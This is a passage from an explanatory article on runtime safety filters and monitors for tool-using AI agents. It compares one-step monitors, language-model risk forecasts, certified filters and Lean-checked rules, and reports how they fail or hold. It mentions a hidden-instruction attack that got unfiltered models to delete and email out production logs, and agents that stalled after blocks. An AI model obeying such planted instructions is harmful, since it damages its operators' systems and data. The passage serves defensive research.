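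Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable safety signals, which few software tasks have, and that each filter is trained for one fixed definition of safety. A company that changed its budget rule might have to retrain the filter.

### Why a one-step monitor acts too late

Most guardrails check whether the next action is harmful in itself. On the dry road, a car at speed 4 needs 10 metres to stop. A monitor of this kind would still let it coast from 13 metres to 9, then to 5 and then to 1, because none of these steps hits the wall. It would first block an action at 1 metre, three steps after the last chance to avoid the crash.

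Pandya and colleagues found this effect in their driving test, where they trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. They paired it with a fallback policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. The pair did little better than the unprotected driver because the monitor handed over control too late for the fallback to recover. The same monitor with "stop" as its fallback had the lowest failure rate, but only because the test ended the run before the car crashed. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) likewise warns that step-by-step checks may detect a harmful outcome only after the system has committed to it.

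Looking further ahead helps only if the forecasts are good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used language models to forecast the risks of an agent's actions and blocked those that looked dangerous. In digital office work, this raised the safety scores of all four models they tested, including GPT-5.6-Terra, which went from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100. In simulated household tasks, however, the share of runs confirmed both safe and successful rose for only one of the four models. The forecasts also became less reliable as they looked further ahead. In the office tasks, the agents used about six times as many tokens.

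The higher safety scores don't prove that the forecasts were useful, since an agent that gets almost nothing done also breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts given to a filter around Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. They also tried each action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it. Violations still occurred later in the run, because knowing the result of one action isn't enough to tell whether the agent can continue safely.

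When a filter blocks an action and offers no fallback, the work often stops. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions, and repeated themselves or stalled until they ran out of turns. Stopping is harmless if waiting is safe, but in the database migration, the agent would keep paying rent for the new server.

### Proved filters for software

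Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, come closest to a language-agent filter that looks ahead and has a proven guarantee. An engineer describes the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether somebody has confirmed the change. The engineer also lists the set F(x, u) of possible results for each action. The method then uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how often each result occurs.

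Because the logs are limited, the method considers every set of probabilities q that is compatible with them. It calculates the highest possible risk of harm within k steps:

Vₖ(x) = max over permitted actions and compatible q of the average of Vₖ₋₁(x⁺) under q.

Harmful states have a value of 1, and stopping has a value of 0. The method forbids actions one at a time until the risk from the starting state is below a chosen budget. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the bound then holds for any agent behind the filter, because the calculation covers every choice the filter permits. The company can therefore replace the language model without collecting new data. A conformal bound measured under one policy, by contrast, can fail under another.

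Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system with a 5% risk budget. The logs came from a careful agent and contained no examples of the dangerous actions. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. Their filter assumed the worst listed result for any action the logs didn't cover, and prevented the harm by forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

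They then placed the same filter around a scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen models. None caused harm in 1,050 runs, although one of them had caused harm in 84.7% of its runs without the filter. Hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out had also succeeded against the largest unfiltered model in 31 of 39 attempts. The filter blocked the deletion every time, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

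The models' age and size matter little here, because the bound covers every agent. The environment is the weaker part of the evidence, because Baheri and Wei built it and knew its rules. Their proof holds only if the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next, the list of results is complete and stopping is always safe. When they removed the confirmation fact, a statistical test detected the problem, but they stress that such a test can never show that the facts are sufficient. In the migration, stopping would also have to include cancelling the new server or handing it over.

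*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that its filter allows a tool call only if the call meets a company's rules. The filter checks every call against these rules, which are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A rule can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. In simulated customer service, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it, and the number of tasks they completed changed little.

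The theorem covers only the rules written in Lean. With the filter, a language model that judged the runs against the company's full policy still found violations in 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% without it. The rules also check only what has already happened, so a permitted call may leave the agent without a safe next step unless the people who wrote the rules have ruled that out.

### Where a proof is possible

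| Filter | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Exact equations, a true reading of the state and a working fallback | The system never leaves its limits |
| Baheri and Wei | Sufficient facts, a complete list of results, logs and a safe stop | The risk of harm stays below a budget, with a chosen confidence |
| Sankar and colleagues | Correct rules and trustworthy records | No forbidden call goes through |
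| ReGuard | A realistic simulator for training | Nothing beyond its test results |
| Forecasts by a language model | A language model that predicts risks well | Nothing beyond its test results |

A proved filter for software has to predict only how each action can affect the facts in the constraints, not everything on a server. This is often possible for permissions, payments with a fixed maximum, bookings and database transactions, because one service controls the change and has documented rules. In the migration, an engineer could list every effect of "copy this batch" on the two copies and the budget.

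Nobody can do the same for a general command line, where a single line may run any program, or for a web page that anyone can edit. Sankar and colleagues' filter blocks shell commands for this reason. Giving an agent a small set of specific tools makes a proof easier but limits what the agent can do. In a second set of tests, where the filter allowed agents to read data but not to change it, hidden or direct attacks succeeded far less often, but agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 53.1%.

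A learned monitor can still be useful on top of a proved filter if it can only veto actions. When it vetoes a permitted action, the agent uses the fallback instead, which is always safe by the induction argument for model predictive shielding. A false alarm then wastes time, and a missed danger leaves the proved filter's protection unchanged.
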